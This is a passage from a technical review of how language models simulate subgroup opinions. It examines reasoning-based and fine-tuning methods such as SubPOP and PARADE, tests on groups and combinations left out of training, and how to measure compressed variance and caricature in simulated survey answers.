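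Wang and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning works better than stating the attributes. Their figures support this for the population, where the trained models' error fell from 0.095 to 0.075. For groups, which are the prediction target, the squared error was slightly higher with reasoning than with stating the attributes.

### Baseline or shift

Attributes can improve a prediction through the baseline as well as the shift, but only the shift involves knowledge about particular groups. The baseline should be the same for every annotator, yet models estimated it more accurately when the prompt described one, apparently because they then allowed for more disagreement. Given only the text, models put the offended share below 10 percent for 37.1 percent of texts, compared with 25.6 percent when they reasoned about attributes. The share was actually below 10 percent for 16.8 percent of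 texts.

The evidence on the shift is weaker. Models that saw the attributes but did not reason about them predicted no shift for the vast majority of judgements. Reasoning did produce shifts, and on average they matched which groups tend to find texts more or less offensive than others do. Such tendencies could come from a table of group averages, so Wang and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell when a group would depart from its usual tendency on a particular text. The prompted models with reasoning could, but their predictions of the direction beat chance by less than 4 percentage points. (Wang and colleagues call these departures interactions. They are between a group and a text, not between two attributes.)

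To see whether the shifts affected the final answers, the researchers replaced each shift with one the same model had predicted for another, randomly chosen text. They tested this in two models on one dataset. If the original shifts were informative, performance should have fallen. Instead, the F1 score for individuals rose in three of the four cases, including from 0.458 to 0.500 in the larger model with reasoning. Perhaps the random shifts just made the models answer "offensive" more often. Replacing the baseline in the same way lowered the score in all four cases, so the final answers depended more reliably on the model's predictions about the crowd than on its predictions about the annotator.

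The shift also had little to explain, because no single attribute accounted for more than 6.2 percent of the variation in judgements of the same text, and two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. A better test of reasoning would use questions on which groups differ more. Even then, models may not take every attribute into account, since step-by-step instructions did not stop them from collapsing two identities into one.

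### Groups left out of training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could reason about groups absent from its training data. They trained one model, Llama-8B, on the D3CODE dataset and left out one value of each attribute: Oceania, Brazil, people over 50, people whose gender was recorded as "other", and one level of socioeconomic status.

| | Groups in training | Groups left out |
|---|---|---|
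| Individuals, accuracy | 0.546 | 0.556 |
| Groups, squared error | 0.255 | 0.310 |
| Population, squared error | 0.070 | 0.122 |

The model did equally well on individuals from the groups left out and on other individuals, but its estimates of shares were clearly worse for the groups left out. Part of that difference may be sampling noise, if fewer annotators from those groups judged each text. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning model can generalise to unseen groups. But they report this test only for the version with reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the model generalised better with reasoning than it would have with only the attributes stated.

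The test also holds out single values rather than combinations of them, so it provides little evidence about whether a model trained separately on Brazilians and on older people could predict the opinions of older Brazilians.

### Reasons that models leave out

The reasons a model gives may draw on a narrower range of values than people's reasons do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,618 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, with 51,776 verdicts and the reasons commenters gave for them. Ten models released up to early 2025 judged the same dilemmas, and the study sorted the values in all the reasons into 60 categories. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions but 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

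This matters for subgroups whose opinion depends on an uncommon reason. In the earlier example of the parent who works nights, a model that mostly gives reasons about autonomy and care might never mention the school run.

Russo and colleagues then gave the models the missing values. For each topic, they estimated how often people appealed to each of the 60 values, drew random value profiles from these frequencies, and had a model judge each dilemma many times with a different profile each time. The gap between the models' and people's share of "acceptable" verdicts fell to 8 percentage points, compared with 22 points for the best method without profiles, a panel of several models. Telling the model to answer as someone of a particular age and gender left gaps of 27 to 29 points.

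The content of the 60 specific values seems to have mattered, because Russo and colleagues found no improvement with profiles built from the six broader categories of moral foundations theory, such as care and fairness. If varied prompts alone had produced the varied verdicts, as they may have done for Wang and colleagues, those profiles would probably have helped too. The gain from the 60 values is the largest gain from reasons in any of these studies, but it applies to one online community as a whole. The researchers also estimated the value frequencies from all the reasons in the dataset, apparently including those for the dilemmas they were predicting.

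Groups can also give the same answer for different reasons. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited 744 people for *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, from six groups that combined age (young or old) with ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered common-sense questions, and marked the words that supported their choice. The groups marked partly different words even on items where all six gave the same answer. In the two sets of reviews, young Black participants agreed least with the others.

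Jakobsen and colleagues compared the words participants marked with the words that most influenced 16 language models. Models that matched a group's answers well did not necessarily match the words it marked. We would expect this if a model can match how often a group gives each answer without modelling the group's reasons, but marked words are a limited substitute for reasons. Only one person from each group judged each item, so we can't tell from the data how much two young Black participants would have differed. Some of the apparent difference between groups may be ordinary variation between people.

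### Rationalisations and giveaways

Respondents may also invent their reasons after the fact. Someone might oppose a policy because their party does, then look for a respectable argument and give that as their reason. The order of questions in PRIMEX does not prevent this, because respondents chose an answer first and justified it immediately afterwards.

None of these designs can rule out rationalisation. That would take an experiment that changes people's reasons, for example by telling some supporters of animal research that a new method has made the animals unnecessary, and then measures whether their opinions change. When Wang and colleagues replaced the shifts, they changed the model's reasoning, not people's reasons. The reasoning in their training data was itself rationalisation, because another model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote it after being given the correct answer. This may be why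 reasoning made the trained models less accurate on individuals but barely changed the accuracy of the prompted models, which never saw the answers.

Giveaways, where an explanation reveals the answer, are easier to exclude. The model-written explanations rule them out, but the gain was 1.15 points. The cross-topic test makes them unlikely, but the gain was 0.4 points and not significant. Wang and colleagues' prompted models had no human explanation to copy from. In Russo and colleagues' study, a value profile for a whole topic can't reveal one commenter's verdict, although it may convey whether people tend to be lenient on that topic. The evidence that reasons help is therefore strongest for a general stock of human reasons and weaker for the reasons an individual states.

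All of these predictions are for individuals, single groups or whole populations. Wang and colleagues listed several attributes in each annotator profile, but they scored groups along one attribute at a time because data on intersections were too sparse. PRIMEX has 122 Black respondents, so if one in ten were Republican, it would include about a dozen Black Republicans. None of these studies gives a model the reasons of Republicans and of Black Americans and then scores its prediction for Black Republicans.

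## Training on component groups and testing on combinations left out

A model can also learn opinions directly from survey answers, without anyone's reasons. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by training the model further on new examples, here the answers of real groups. If a model trained only on these answers could predict the opinions of an unseen combination of groups, that would show that answer frequencies can be enough for this.

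Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset for this kind of training. It has 3,229 questions from Pew surveys and the response distributions of 22 groups, for a total of about 70,000 group-question pairs. Each group is defined by a single attribute, such as being Southern, female or Hindu, or earning less than $30,000. The model takes the attribute and the question as input, and training moves its answer probabilities towards the group's real distribution.

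The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the real share that chooses answer i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. If a group splits 70–30, predictions of 50–50 and 90–10 are both off by 20 points, but their KL divergences are 0.08 and 0.15. The divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that some people give approaches zero, so the loss discourages a model from putting all its probability on the most common answer. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on only the most common answer of each group, its Wasserstein distance from the real answers was 0.163, hardly better than the 0.173 with prompting alone. Training on full distributions reduced the distance to 0.106.

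They ran this test on about 500 contentious Pew questions that SubPOP leaves out.

| Average distance from real answers | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, no training | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| After training on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Reduction | 39% | 40% | 37% | 32% |

For comparison, assigning every answer the same probability gives a distance of 0.178, and the noise floor is 0.031. Suh and colleagues report a reduction of 32 to 46 percent, although the reduction calculated from these averages is at most 40 percent. The gains were similar, at 39 to 42 percent, on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

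### Groups absent from SubPOP

Suh and colleagues then tested the trained Llama-2-7B on 23 groups that were not in the training data. For each group, they computed the share of the gap between prompting and the noise floor that training had closed. For people aged 18 to 29, this was (0.185 − 0.096) / (0.185 − 0.023), or 55 percent. The average was 43 percent for the new groups and 47 percent for the groups in the training data.

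All 23 are single groups, such as Midwesterners, Catholics and independents. Suh and colleagues say they did not explore intersections.

Many of the new groups are also similar to groups in the training data. Very conservative people resemble conservatives, and high school graduates fall between people who did not finish high school and people with a degree. Age groups are a harder case because SubPOP includes none, yet training still closed 45 percent of the gap for them on average. The gains were smallest for people whose race was "other" (28 percent) and for Orthodox Christians (30 percent).

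Some of the improvement may come from learning how Americans in general answer. Most groups answer much as the nation does, so a model that learns this will do better on every group, including those it wasn't trained on. To check whether the model also uses the group label in the prompt, Suh and colleagues compared each group's real answers with the model's predictions for other groups. If the model uses the label, its predictions for postgraduates should be closer to postgraduates' answers than to those of people without a high school diploma. The trained model roughly showed this pattern across six levels of education, although it was trained on only two of them, and the untrained model did not. So the trained model does use the label, but this check doesn't measure how much of the 43 percent depends on it.

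### From old questions to new ones

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, studied how this kind of training carries over to new questions. Jo trained a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on the national answers to about 1,000 Pew questions. On questions left out of training, the average distance between the model's answers and the real ones fell from 0.22 to 0.13, almost as low as the 0.12 on the training questions.

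Much of this gain may not involve learning any opinions. Jo also tried changing only the model's temperature, a single number that controls how even all of its probabilities are. The best setting reduced the average distance to 0.17, which achieved more than half of the improvement from training.

Jo also tested the model across topics, training it on one of eight, such as religion or technology, and testing it on the others. Predictions improved for all but one combination of training and test topics. The largest gains came from training on politics or COVID and testing on trust in institutions. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely two topics are related. The largest gains fit this conclusion, but here too, predictions may have improved almost everywhere because training made the probabilities more even, which would help on any topic.

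Fine-tuning can also make predictions worse. *Demographic Pluralism* includes a comparison with a method by Yong Cao and colleagues (2025), which trains a model on national response distributions with a KL loss. On new questions, this training reduced the distance from 0.327 to 0.217 for Mistral-7B but raised it from 0.394 to 0.539 for Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison used one training run for each model, so unsuitable settings may have caused the increase.

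### One add-on for each attribute value

These studies trained on whole nations or single groups. PARADE, the system by Cao and colleagues that sums small add-ons, is the one that addresses combinations directly. Each add-on is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a grid of weights, W. A LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner grids, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 33,000 at the thickness PARADE uses.

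The main experiments use the World Values Survey and describe each respondent by eight attributes: gender, age group, country, religion, education, marital status, employment, and urban or rural residence. The attributes have 106 values in total, 66 of which are countries, so PARADE needs 106 demographic LoRAs, one for each value. Training a separate LoRA for every possible profile would require 3.4 million of them.

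In the first of two training stages, a shared task LoRA learns to answer survey questions in the right format. Cao and colleagues remove the respondents' attributes and replace their answers with random valid ones, so this LoRA can't learn any opinions. They then freeze it.

The second stage uses the real answers of 700 respondents. For an urban, unmarried Catholic student in Peru, the system switches on the LoRAs for her attributes and adjusts all eight together to make her answers more probable. Each LoRA therefore only has to account for what the other seven do not, much like a main effect in a regression. This should avoid counting the same difference twice when groups overlap. Adjusting the LoRAs together also means PARADE needs individual respondents whose attributes are all known, whereas the additive rule needs only the totals for each group.

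To help the LoRAs work together, the system learns a weight between 0.5 and 1.5 for each attribute, so country, for instance, can have more influence than gender. It also penalises demographic LoRAs that respond to the same input features as the task LoRA.

To predict the answers of a new profile, PARADE adds everything up in each layer:

layer weights = W + task LoRA + Σ (attribute's weight × LoRA for the person's value)

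The prompt contains only the question and its possible answers. Neither the training data nor the prompt includes any reasons, so if PARADE succeeds on unseen combinations, a model does not need to be given reasons to do so. (The underlying language model has of course read plenty of people's reasons in ordinary text.)

The weight contributions add exactly within one layer, but later layers are nonlinear, so the opinions don't simply add and the complete model can produce some interactions. It has no component specific to a particular combination, and Cao and colleagues leave adding one to future work.

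### The wrong baseline in the derivation

Cao and colleagues derive their sum from the product rule, which requires the population's real answers. They use the untuned language model's answers instead.

This could change the prediction a great deal. In the constructed example where 50 percent of the population says yes, the product rule predicts that 59 percent of people in both groups will say yes. If the untuned model instead estimated that 80 percent of the population says yes, the rule would predict 26 percent.

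The substitution probably does little harm, because PARADE never computes the formula. It switches on one LoRA per attribute for every respondent, so the two gender LoRAs, for example, can both learn the same correction to a bad starting point. Cao and colleagues present the derivation as motivation for adding LoRAs, not as proof that this works, so the case for PARADE depends on its test results.

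### Results on unseen profiles

The test for unseen combinations used people whose complete set of eight values does not appear in the training data, although each value does. The questions were also new. Cao and colleagues compared PARADE with six other methods on three language models, two surveys and five measures, which gives 30 settings. PARADE came first in 24 and second in four. The six settings where it did not come first all used the model Ministral-3-8B, and five of them used the second survey, SocioBench.

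PARADE also had one of its best results with Ministral on the World Values Survey. Its KL divergence was 2.45, which is 47.1 percent lower than the 4.63 of SimVBG, the strongest alternative. SimVBG is a prompting method that turns each profile into a backstory.

These divergences are large because of how Cao and colleagues compute them. They take one answer from each simulated person, count the answers, and assign a probability of one in 100 million to any answer that nobody gave. If 10 percent of real people chose that answer, it alone adds 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.00000001), or about 2.3, to the divergence. A divergence of 2.45 therefore suggests that roughly a tenth of real respondents gave answers that none of PARADE's simulated people gave. For SimVBG, the share was perhaps a fifth. PARADE's improvement does not depend on this penalty, because PARADE also reduced the Wasserstein distance,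 which has no such penalty, by 38.5 percent compared with the best alternative on that measure.

Cao and colleagues also removed parts of PARADE one at a time, using Ministral on the World Values Survey's standard test, which did not require profiles to be unseen.

| Version | Correct answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 47.7% | 2.34 |
| No task LoRA | 48.3% | 4.06 |
| No learned weights | 47.3% | 3.53 |
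| No penalty for overlap | 46.2% | 4.19 |
| No demographic LoRAs | 27.0% | 16.53 |

The last row does not establish that demographic information is essential, because removing the demographic LoRAs also removes the only part of PARADE that trains on real answers. The remaining model has been trained to give random answers, and it does worse than the untuned model, which got 37.0 percent right.

A fairer comparison is with one of the six alternatives, a single ordinary LoRA trained on the same respondents' real answers but given no attributes. It got 47.9 percent right, about the same as PARADE, but its KL divergence was 11.97. Without attributes, the model has no basis for giving two people different answers to the same question, so it predicts one answer for everyone and misses the others. The demographic LoRAs therefore mainly make the predicted answers more varied.

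### Variety in the right places

The variation in PARADE's answers must partly follow real differences between people, because PARADE was still correct about as often as the ordinary LoRA. Purely random variation would have lowered its accuracy. For example, if real answers split 50–30–20, giving everyone the most common answer is correct 50 percent of the time, but assigning answers at random in those proportions is correct only 38 percent of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04).

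Those could be differences between countries. The data covers 66 countries, so a model that reduced every profile to its country might do quite well on this test while being just as collapsed as the prompted models.

PARADE's scores can't rule this out because Cao and colleagues compare distributions for all 100 test respondents pooled together, where errors for different subgroups can cancel out. They explain that complete profiles are too rare to measure separately, which is true, but pairs of attributes are common enough. The training used only 700 of 92,469 eligible respondents, and the rest could supply real distributions for groups such as divorced Catholics or Muslim students. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses a similar procedure, building one observed and one simulated distribution for each subgroup and question.

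### How new the unseen profiles were

The 700 training respondents have 678 different profiles, so almost anyone else's profile will be new. Of the respondents set aside for testing (apparently 1,000), 915 met the criteria for unseen combinations. If that total is right, the standard test also consisted mostly of unseen profiles. That would explain why PARADE's divergence with Ministral was nearly the same on both tests (2.34 and 2.45), and the comparison would be of little use for measuring how much harder unseen combinations are.

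On SocioBench, scores were clearly worse for unseen profiles. With Qwen3.5-9B, for example, PARADE's divergence rose from 4.4 to 7.9. But that test had only 10 respondents per topic instead of 100, and with so few people more answer options go unused. The smaller sample is the more likely cause, because the divergence of SimVBG, which had no training profiles to generalise from, rose by a similar amount, from 4.6 to 8.9.

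An unseen profile can also differ very little from a familiar one, since a test respondent may share seven of eight values with somebody in the training data. Cao and colleagues exclude only exact matches on all eight values from training and do not report whether any pair of values in the test data was new.

Some pairs of attributes were probably absent from PARADE's training data. With 700 respondents from 66 countries, the average country has about 11. If one in ten people in a country are self-employed, the chance that none of the 11 is self-employed is 0.9¹¹, or about 31 percent. A fair number of test respondents may therefore combine a country with another attribute in a way that did not appear in training, while combinations such as urban women were common. Scoring respondents with unseen combinations separately from the rest would test recombination much better, without any new training.

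### Subgroups built from separate shares

*Demographic Pluralism* describes a method that trains on no opinion data, so every group's answers are unseen. Given a question and a country, a language model chooses the relevant attributes from a short list, and the system lists their combinations. The system then writes several different perspectives for each combination, predicts the answers from each perspective, and averages the predictions into a distribution for the group.

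The system can combine the groups into a country by weighting them by size. Public statistics usually give only the share of each separate attribute, so the system estimates the size of each combined group by multiplying these shares. If 10 percent of a country belongs to an ethnic minority, 10 percent is Muslim, and all of the Muslims belong to that minority, this method estimates that Muslims in the minority make up 1 percent of the country, when they actually make up 10 percent.

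| Group | Real share | Product of shares | After removing the impossible group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim, minority | 10% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Muslim, majority | 0% | 9% | removed |
| Not Muslim, minority | 0% | 9% | 9.9% |
| Not Muslim, majority | 90% | 81% | 89.0% |

The system asks a language model to remove implausible combinations and then rescales the rest, as in the last column. Even if the model correctly removes the Muslims outside the minority, the Muslims inside it still get about a ninth of their real weight. *Demographic Pluralism* warns that the filter may also exclude real minority intersections, which are the hardest subgroups to survey.

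The weights had little effect on national predictions. Weighting every group equally made them slightly more accurate (a distance of 0.268 instead of 0.275 with Qwen2.5-7B), apparently because the predictions were worse for the larger groups. As with poststratification, the weights don't affect the estimate for any single group.

To check the method against real subgroups, the researchers used individual survey answers to rebuild the distributions of 79 percent of the groups, about 724,000 combinations of a group and a question. The average distance was 0.267 for these subgroups and 0.211 for whole countries. When the system wrote only one perspective per group, the subgroup figure was 0.381. Part of the remaining distance is sampling noise, because the method creates about 32 groups for each question and country, and a national sample of 1,000 people would contain only about thirty per group.

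This is a far larger check on intersections than PARADE's, but it does not show whether the model combined the attributes well. Testing that would require comparing each subgroup's prediction with predictions for its component groups, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos did.

### A ladder of hold-outs

Tests on "unseen" groups can be put in order by how much they withhold.

| Left out of training | Example | What the model must do | Who has tested it |
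|---|---|---|---|
| One complete profile | Black Republican women over 65 in the Midwest | Rearrange attributes that it has mostly seen together | Cao and colleagues |
| Every profile with a given pair | All Black Republicans | Combine two attributes that it has never seen together | Nobody here |
| An attribute value | All Republicans | Infer a group from ordinary text or from similar groups | Suh and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
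| A pair, on a question absent from training | Black Republicans on a new question | Combine two attributes without knowing what either group answered | Nobody here, except perhaps Cao and colleagues for some respondents |

The order is only approximate. Leaving out all Republicans withholds more than leaving out Black Republicans, but it tests something different, because a model that has never trained on Republicans hasn't learned an effect of party that it can combine with the effect of race. Success on the third rung, which Suh and colleagues and the offensiveness study by Wang and colleagues reached, therefore doesn't imply success on the second. New questions make any rung harder, and Cao and colleagues and Suh and colleagues used them throughout. Jo's study isn't on the ladder because it left out questions and topics but no groups. *Demographic Pluralism* isn't either, because it didn't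 train on survey data.

Training on component groups and testing on combinations left out matches the prediction problem most closely, and the data for it already exist, such as the Pew pairs that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) uses 169 pairs with at least 30 respondents each, from six combinations of attributes such as race with religion and education with income. The researchers fixed these six before computing any results and did not simply choose the ones with the most data.

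To run the test, a researcher would remove all Black Republicans from the training data and recompute the totals for Republicans and for Black Americans without them. Otherwise the totals would still reflect the subgroup's answers. The researcher would then train the model, have it predict the opinions of Black Republicans, and repeat the process for many other pairs of groups.

The predictions and the real answers would also need the same survey weights, which correct for some people being less likely to respond. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that weighted and unweighted answers for pairs differ by an average total variation distance of 0.053. The additive rule's average error for pairs was 0.062, so a mismatch in weighting could easily hide the difference between a model that combines attributes well and one that does not.

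## Checking simulated groups for compressed variance and caricature

A model can misrepresent Black Republicans by making them agree with one another too much, or by placing their answers too far from everyone else's. Researchers often call both faults "flattening", and a single distance between predicted and real answers does not distinguish them. Splitting the variance of the answers into within-group and between-group parts separates the two faults.

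### Three variances

Suppose every answer has a number, such as 1 for "strongly disagree" up to 5 for "strongly agree". By the law of total variance,

total variance = variance within groups + variance between groups.

Within-group variance is the average spread of people's answers around their own group's mean. Between-group variance is the spread of those means around the population mean. The between-group share of the total variance, called eta squared (η²), measures how much of the variation in answers group membership explains.

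In this constructed example, groups explain 10 percent of the variance in real answers and 65 percent in simulated ones.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Between groups | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Within groups | 0.90 | 0.175 |

In the simulation, the total variance has halved but the variance between groups has more than tripled, so compression and caricature can occur together. With two equally large groups whose answers are normally distributed, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other 68 percent of the time among real people and 97 percent of the time in the simulation.

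The share of variance between groups can also mislead on its own. If the variance between groups had stayed at 0.10 while the variance within them fell to 0.05, groups would explain 67 percent of the total, even though the simulated groups were no farther apart than the real ones.

Some compression also arises from asking for one best guess per person. The best guess is the average answer of people with the same profile. If profiles explain 19 percent of the variance in real answers, these guesses have only 19 percent of the real variance, all of it between profiles. Even a perfect predictor's guesses would therefore look badly compressed if treated as a sample of people's answers. But their variance between profiles would not exceed that 19 percent, so any excess is a real error.

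### Compression in simulated individuals

According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that synthetic survey responses vary too little, and that they depend on the wording of the prompt and on when researchers run the model.

The broadest evidence since then comes from digital twins, simulations of particular people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people and compared each person's answers with their twin's. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140 of them.

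Personal detail did not remove the compression. On a 0-to-1 scale, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.252 from the real person's, but by only 0.175 from those of the same model with no personal information and 0.132 from those of a version given only 14 demographic attributes.

Peng and colleagues take the last figure as a sign of stereotyping, but it is weak evidence because the full twin and the demographic version share a model and 14 attributes, while real answers contain individual variation that neither captures. The 500 answers changed the twins little, but the figures don't show that the twins' demographic groups were too far apart.

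Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, asked whether compression also distorts which groups vary most. Six models predicted the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries, one person at a time, from their other answers to the World Values Survey. Within income groups, the standard deviation of real answers averaged 2.17 points on the ten-point scale. The models' standard deviations were 24 to 60 percent smaller. The variance shrinks even more, because a standard deviation 60 percent too small leaves only 16 percent of the variance (0.4²).

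Among real people, life satisfaction varies most in the poorest group. All six models reproduced this broad pattern once Powdthavee had divided each model's figures by its own average, but none matched it exactly. In Claude Sonnet 5, the poorest group's standard deviation was 58 percent above the model's average, compared with 45 percent among real people. The richest group's was 22 percent above average, but close to average among real people.

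The models also mildly exaggerated the difference between rich and poor. With each step up the ten income groups, life satisfaction rose by 0.217 points in the real data and by 0.239 to 0.284 points in the models' predictions.

In a follow-up experiment, Powdthavee changed only the stated income in 2,000 profiles. Sonnet 5's average prediction rose with income, but the spread of its predictions hardly changed. Removing income from the profiles left the pattern in the variation almost intact. The model therefore seems to have reproduced the pattern from the other details in each profile, perhaps because poor people's circumstances differ more from one another. A prompt that names only "low income" might not reproduce it.

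### How CoMPosT measures caricature

Caricature is easiest to recognise in free text. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 wrote comments on computers and electronics. It wrote about the topic when asked for a person's comment, but mostly about identity when asked for a nonbinary person's comment.

Cheng and colleagues define a caricature by two conditions, individuation and exaggeration. Individuation means that the persona's text is distinguishable from that of an unspecified "person" on the same topic. To measure it, they generated 100 texts of each kind, trained a classifier on 80 percent of them and tested it on the rest. Accuracy near 50 percent means the texts are indistinguishable, so there is no caricature. Real groups do say different things about some topics, so high accuracy is not in itself a fault.

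Exaggeration means that the text expresses the persona at the expense of the topic. To measure this, they also had the model write as the persona without any topic. They found the words that distinguish these texts from the default person's texts on the topic, and used them to define a direction from "topic" to "persona" in a space where similar texts lie close together. The score is

(persona on topic − default person on topic) / (persona without topic − default person on topic),

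where each term is the average similarity of the texts to that direction. If the similarities are 0.15 for the persona on the topic, −0.20 for the default person and 0.50 for the persona without a topic, the score is 0.35/0.70 = 0.5. The text then lies halfway between an ordinary comment and a general statement of identity.

GPT-4's simulations were most prone to caricature when they portrayed political groups or marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and when they discussed general, uncontroversial topics. However, the method compares the model's outputs only with each other, not with text by real people, so it can't show whether real nonbinary people also mention their identity more often than others when they discuss computers.

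Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) also concluded that models misrepresent and flatten identity groups. A model can do either without the other. It misrepresents Republicans if it gets their typical opinion wrong, and flattens them if it makes their opinions too similar to one another.

### Caricature in survey answers

Simulated answers to closed questions can be compared with real people's answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic profiles of respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. For each question and attribute, they calculated the share of variance in the simulated answers that was between groups, then subtracted the same share for the real answers.

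Their most striking results concern political views, which explain about 10 percent of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5 percent of the real variation and up to about 67 percent of the simulated variation. The proportion of real people with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories.

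The typical excess was much smaller. On the US survey, the median was 3 to 10 percentage points, and this measure covered only three questions, on general happiness, gender roles and banks. Part of that excess may be a sampling effect, because each model answered for about 100 respondents per question, whereas the real shares came from the full survey. If 100 people answer at random and are sorted into seven groups, group membership will appear to explain about 6 percent of the variance (6/99). The sampling effect could account for much of a 5-point excess, but not for shares of 60 percent.

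A high share may also reflect agreement within groups rather than larger gaps between them, so Chen and colleagues measured the gaps too. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model they tested, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap on the US survey and 2.5 times on the world survey. Small samples also inflate these figures, but some gaps are too large for that to explain. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the gap between education levels was less than 5 points among real respondents and 74 points among simulated ones.

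The exaggeration did not make the models better at predicting individuals' answers. On the US survey, none of them did better than a table that gave the most common answer among people with similar attributes. The table was right 58.9 percent of the time.

### Over-determined personas

*Answering the persona, not the person* measures the exaggerated differences and the missing variation separately. The study built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 in each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 attributes: country, nine facts about the person's circumstances, such as age and education, and 21 personal values. Two models answered 15 attitude questions as each persona, and a regression estimated how much of the variance in answers the attributes explained. The table gives the averages, with the variance of the real answers set to 1.

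| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

The pattern in the constructed example also appears in these real data. The study's term for the excess in the middle row is over-determination, because the persona determines the simulated answer more strongly than the real one. A perfect predictor that gave its best guess for each person would have about 0.192 in that row and almost nothing in the last. Best guesses could therefore explain the missing individual variation, but not why the persona explains 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance as it should. GPT-5-mini's answers are more compressed, while Gemini's contain more exaggerated differences.

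One cause seems to be that the models rely on whichever attribute is closest in meaning to the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, how much a person values equal treatment accounted for 67 percent of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers but 14 percent in real people's answers, where country mattered most. Presumably, many people who value equal treatment doubt that redistribution is the way to achieve it.

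The models were still fairly good at estimating the typical answer for a profile. Their answers had a correlation of 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the typical answer, while the real person's own answer had a correlation of 0.44 with it. The models' answers had a correlation of only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with the real person's answer.

A model can caricature groups on one question and understate the differences between them on another, and averages over 15 questions hide this. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona explained more variance in each model's answers than the total variance in real people's answers. On interest in politics, 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers were "quite interested", compared with 33 percent of people's, and the persona explained much less variance than it does among real people.

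### Simulated answers that vary more than real ones

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that their simulated groups were more dispersed than the real ones, whether the prompt named one, two or three attributes. They call this "a hedge, not a caricature" and conclude that models lose differences between groups rather than variation within them.

They measured dispersion by entropy, which is higher when people spread more evenly over the answers. Predicted entropy exceeded real entropy by 0.18 to 0.23 nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. For example, if a group splits 70–20–10 over three answers and the model predicts 53–30–17, the prediction has 0.20 nats more entropy than the group's real answers.

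Entropy ignores the order of the answers, so it can rise while variance falls. If half of a group chooses 1 on a five-point scale and half chooses 5, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the standard deviation is 2 points. If the group is spread evenly over the five answers, the entropy rises to 1.61 nats but the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points.

A more likely explanation is that the researchers asked the models for different outputs. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked how 1,000 people with a given profile would answer, while the studies that found compression asked for one answer per persona. A model that gives the majority answer on every call may still include the minority answer when asked for the distribution, as in the earlier 70–30 case.

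Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, tested both formats in the same three models, using World Values Survey data from Turkey. With one answer per persona, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.40 to 0.56 times the real one. When the models gave the whole distribution at once, it was 1.26 to 1.37 times the real one. Changing the format was enough to turn too little spread into too much. But these distributions were for one country, not for subgroups, so a direct check would measure the dispersion of the same Pew subgroups in both formats.

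The choice of model also matters, but less. Every model in *Answering the persona, not the person* and the well-being study compressed variance on average, and the Gemini models compressed it least. In the well-being study, Gemini 3.8 Flash reduced the standard deviation by 24 percent, and the other models reduced it by 53 to 60 percent.

The type of question also matters. In Özkan's study, simulated individuals chose among several options in 16 scenarios, and their choices were most concentrated where one option was the sensible or approved one (r = 0.55). A survey question about interest in politics may be similar, since being interested is the respectable answer.

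A simulation can have too much variation within groups and also exaggerate the differences between them. The groups GPT-4o-mini simulated varied more internally than real ones, and its party groups were on average 1.8 times as far from the population as real party groups. The description "a hedge, not a caricature" therefore applies only to the variation within groups.

### What the faults do to an intersection

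In this report's constructed example, 50 percent of the population, 69 percent of group A and 39 percent of group B say yes. The additive rule predicts 58 percent for people in both groups. Suppose that prediction is correct and a model exaggerates differences from the population by a factor of 1.8, as GPT-4o-mini did for party.

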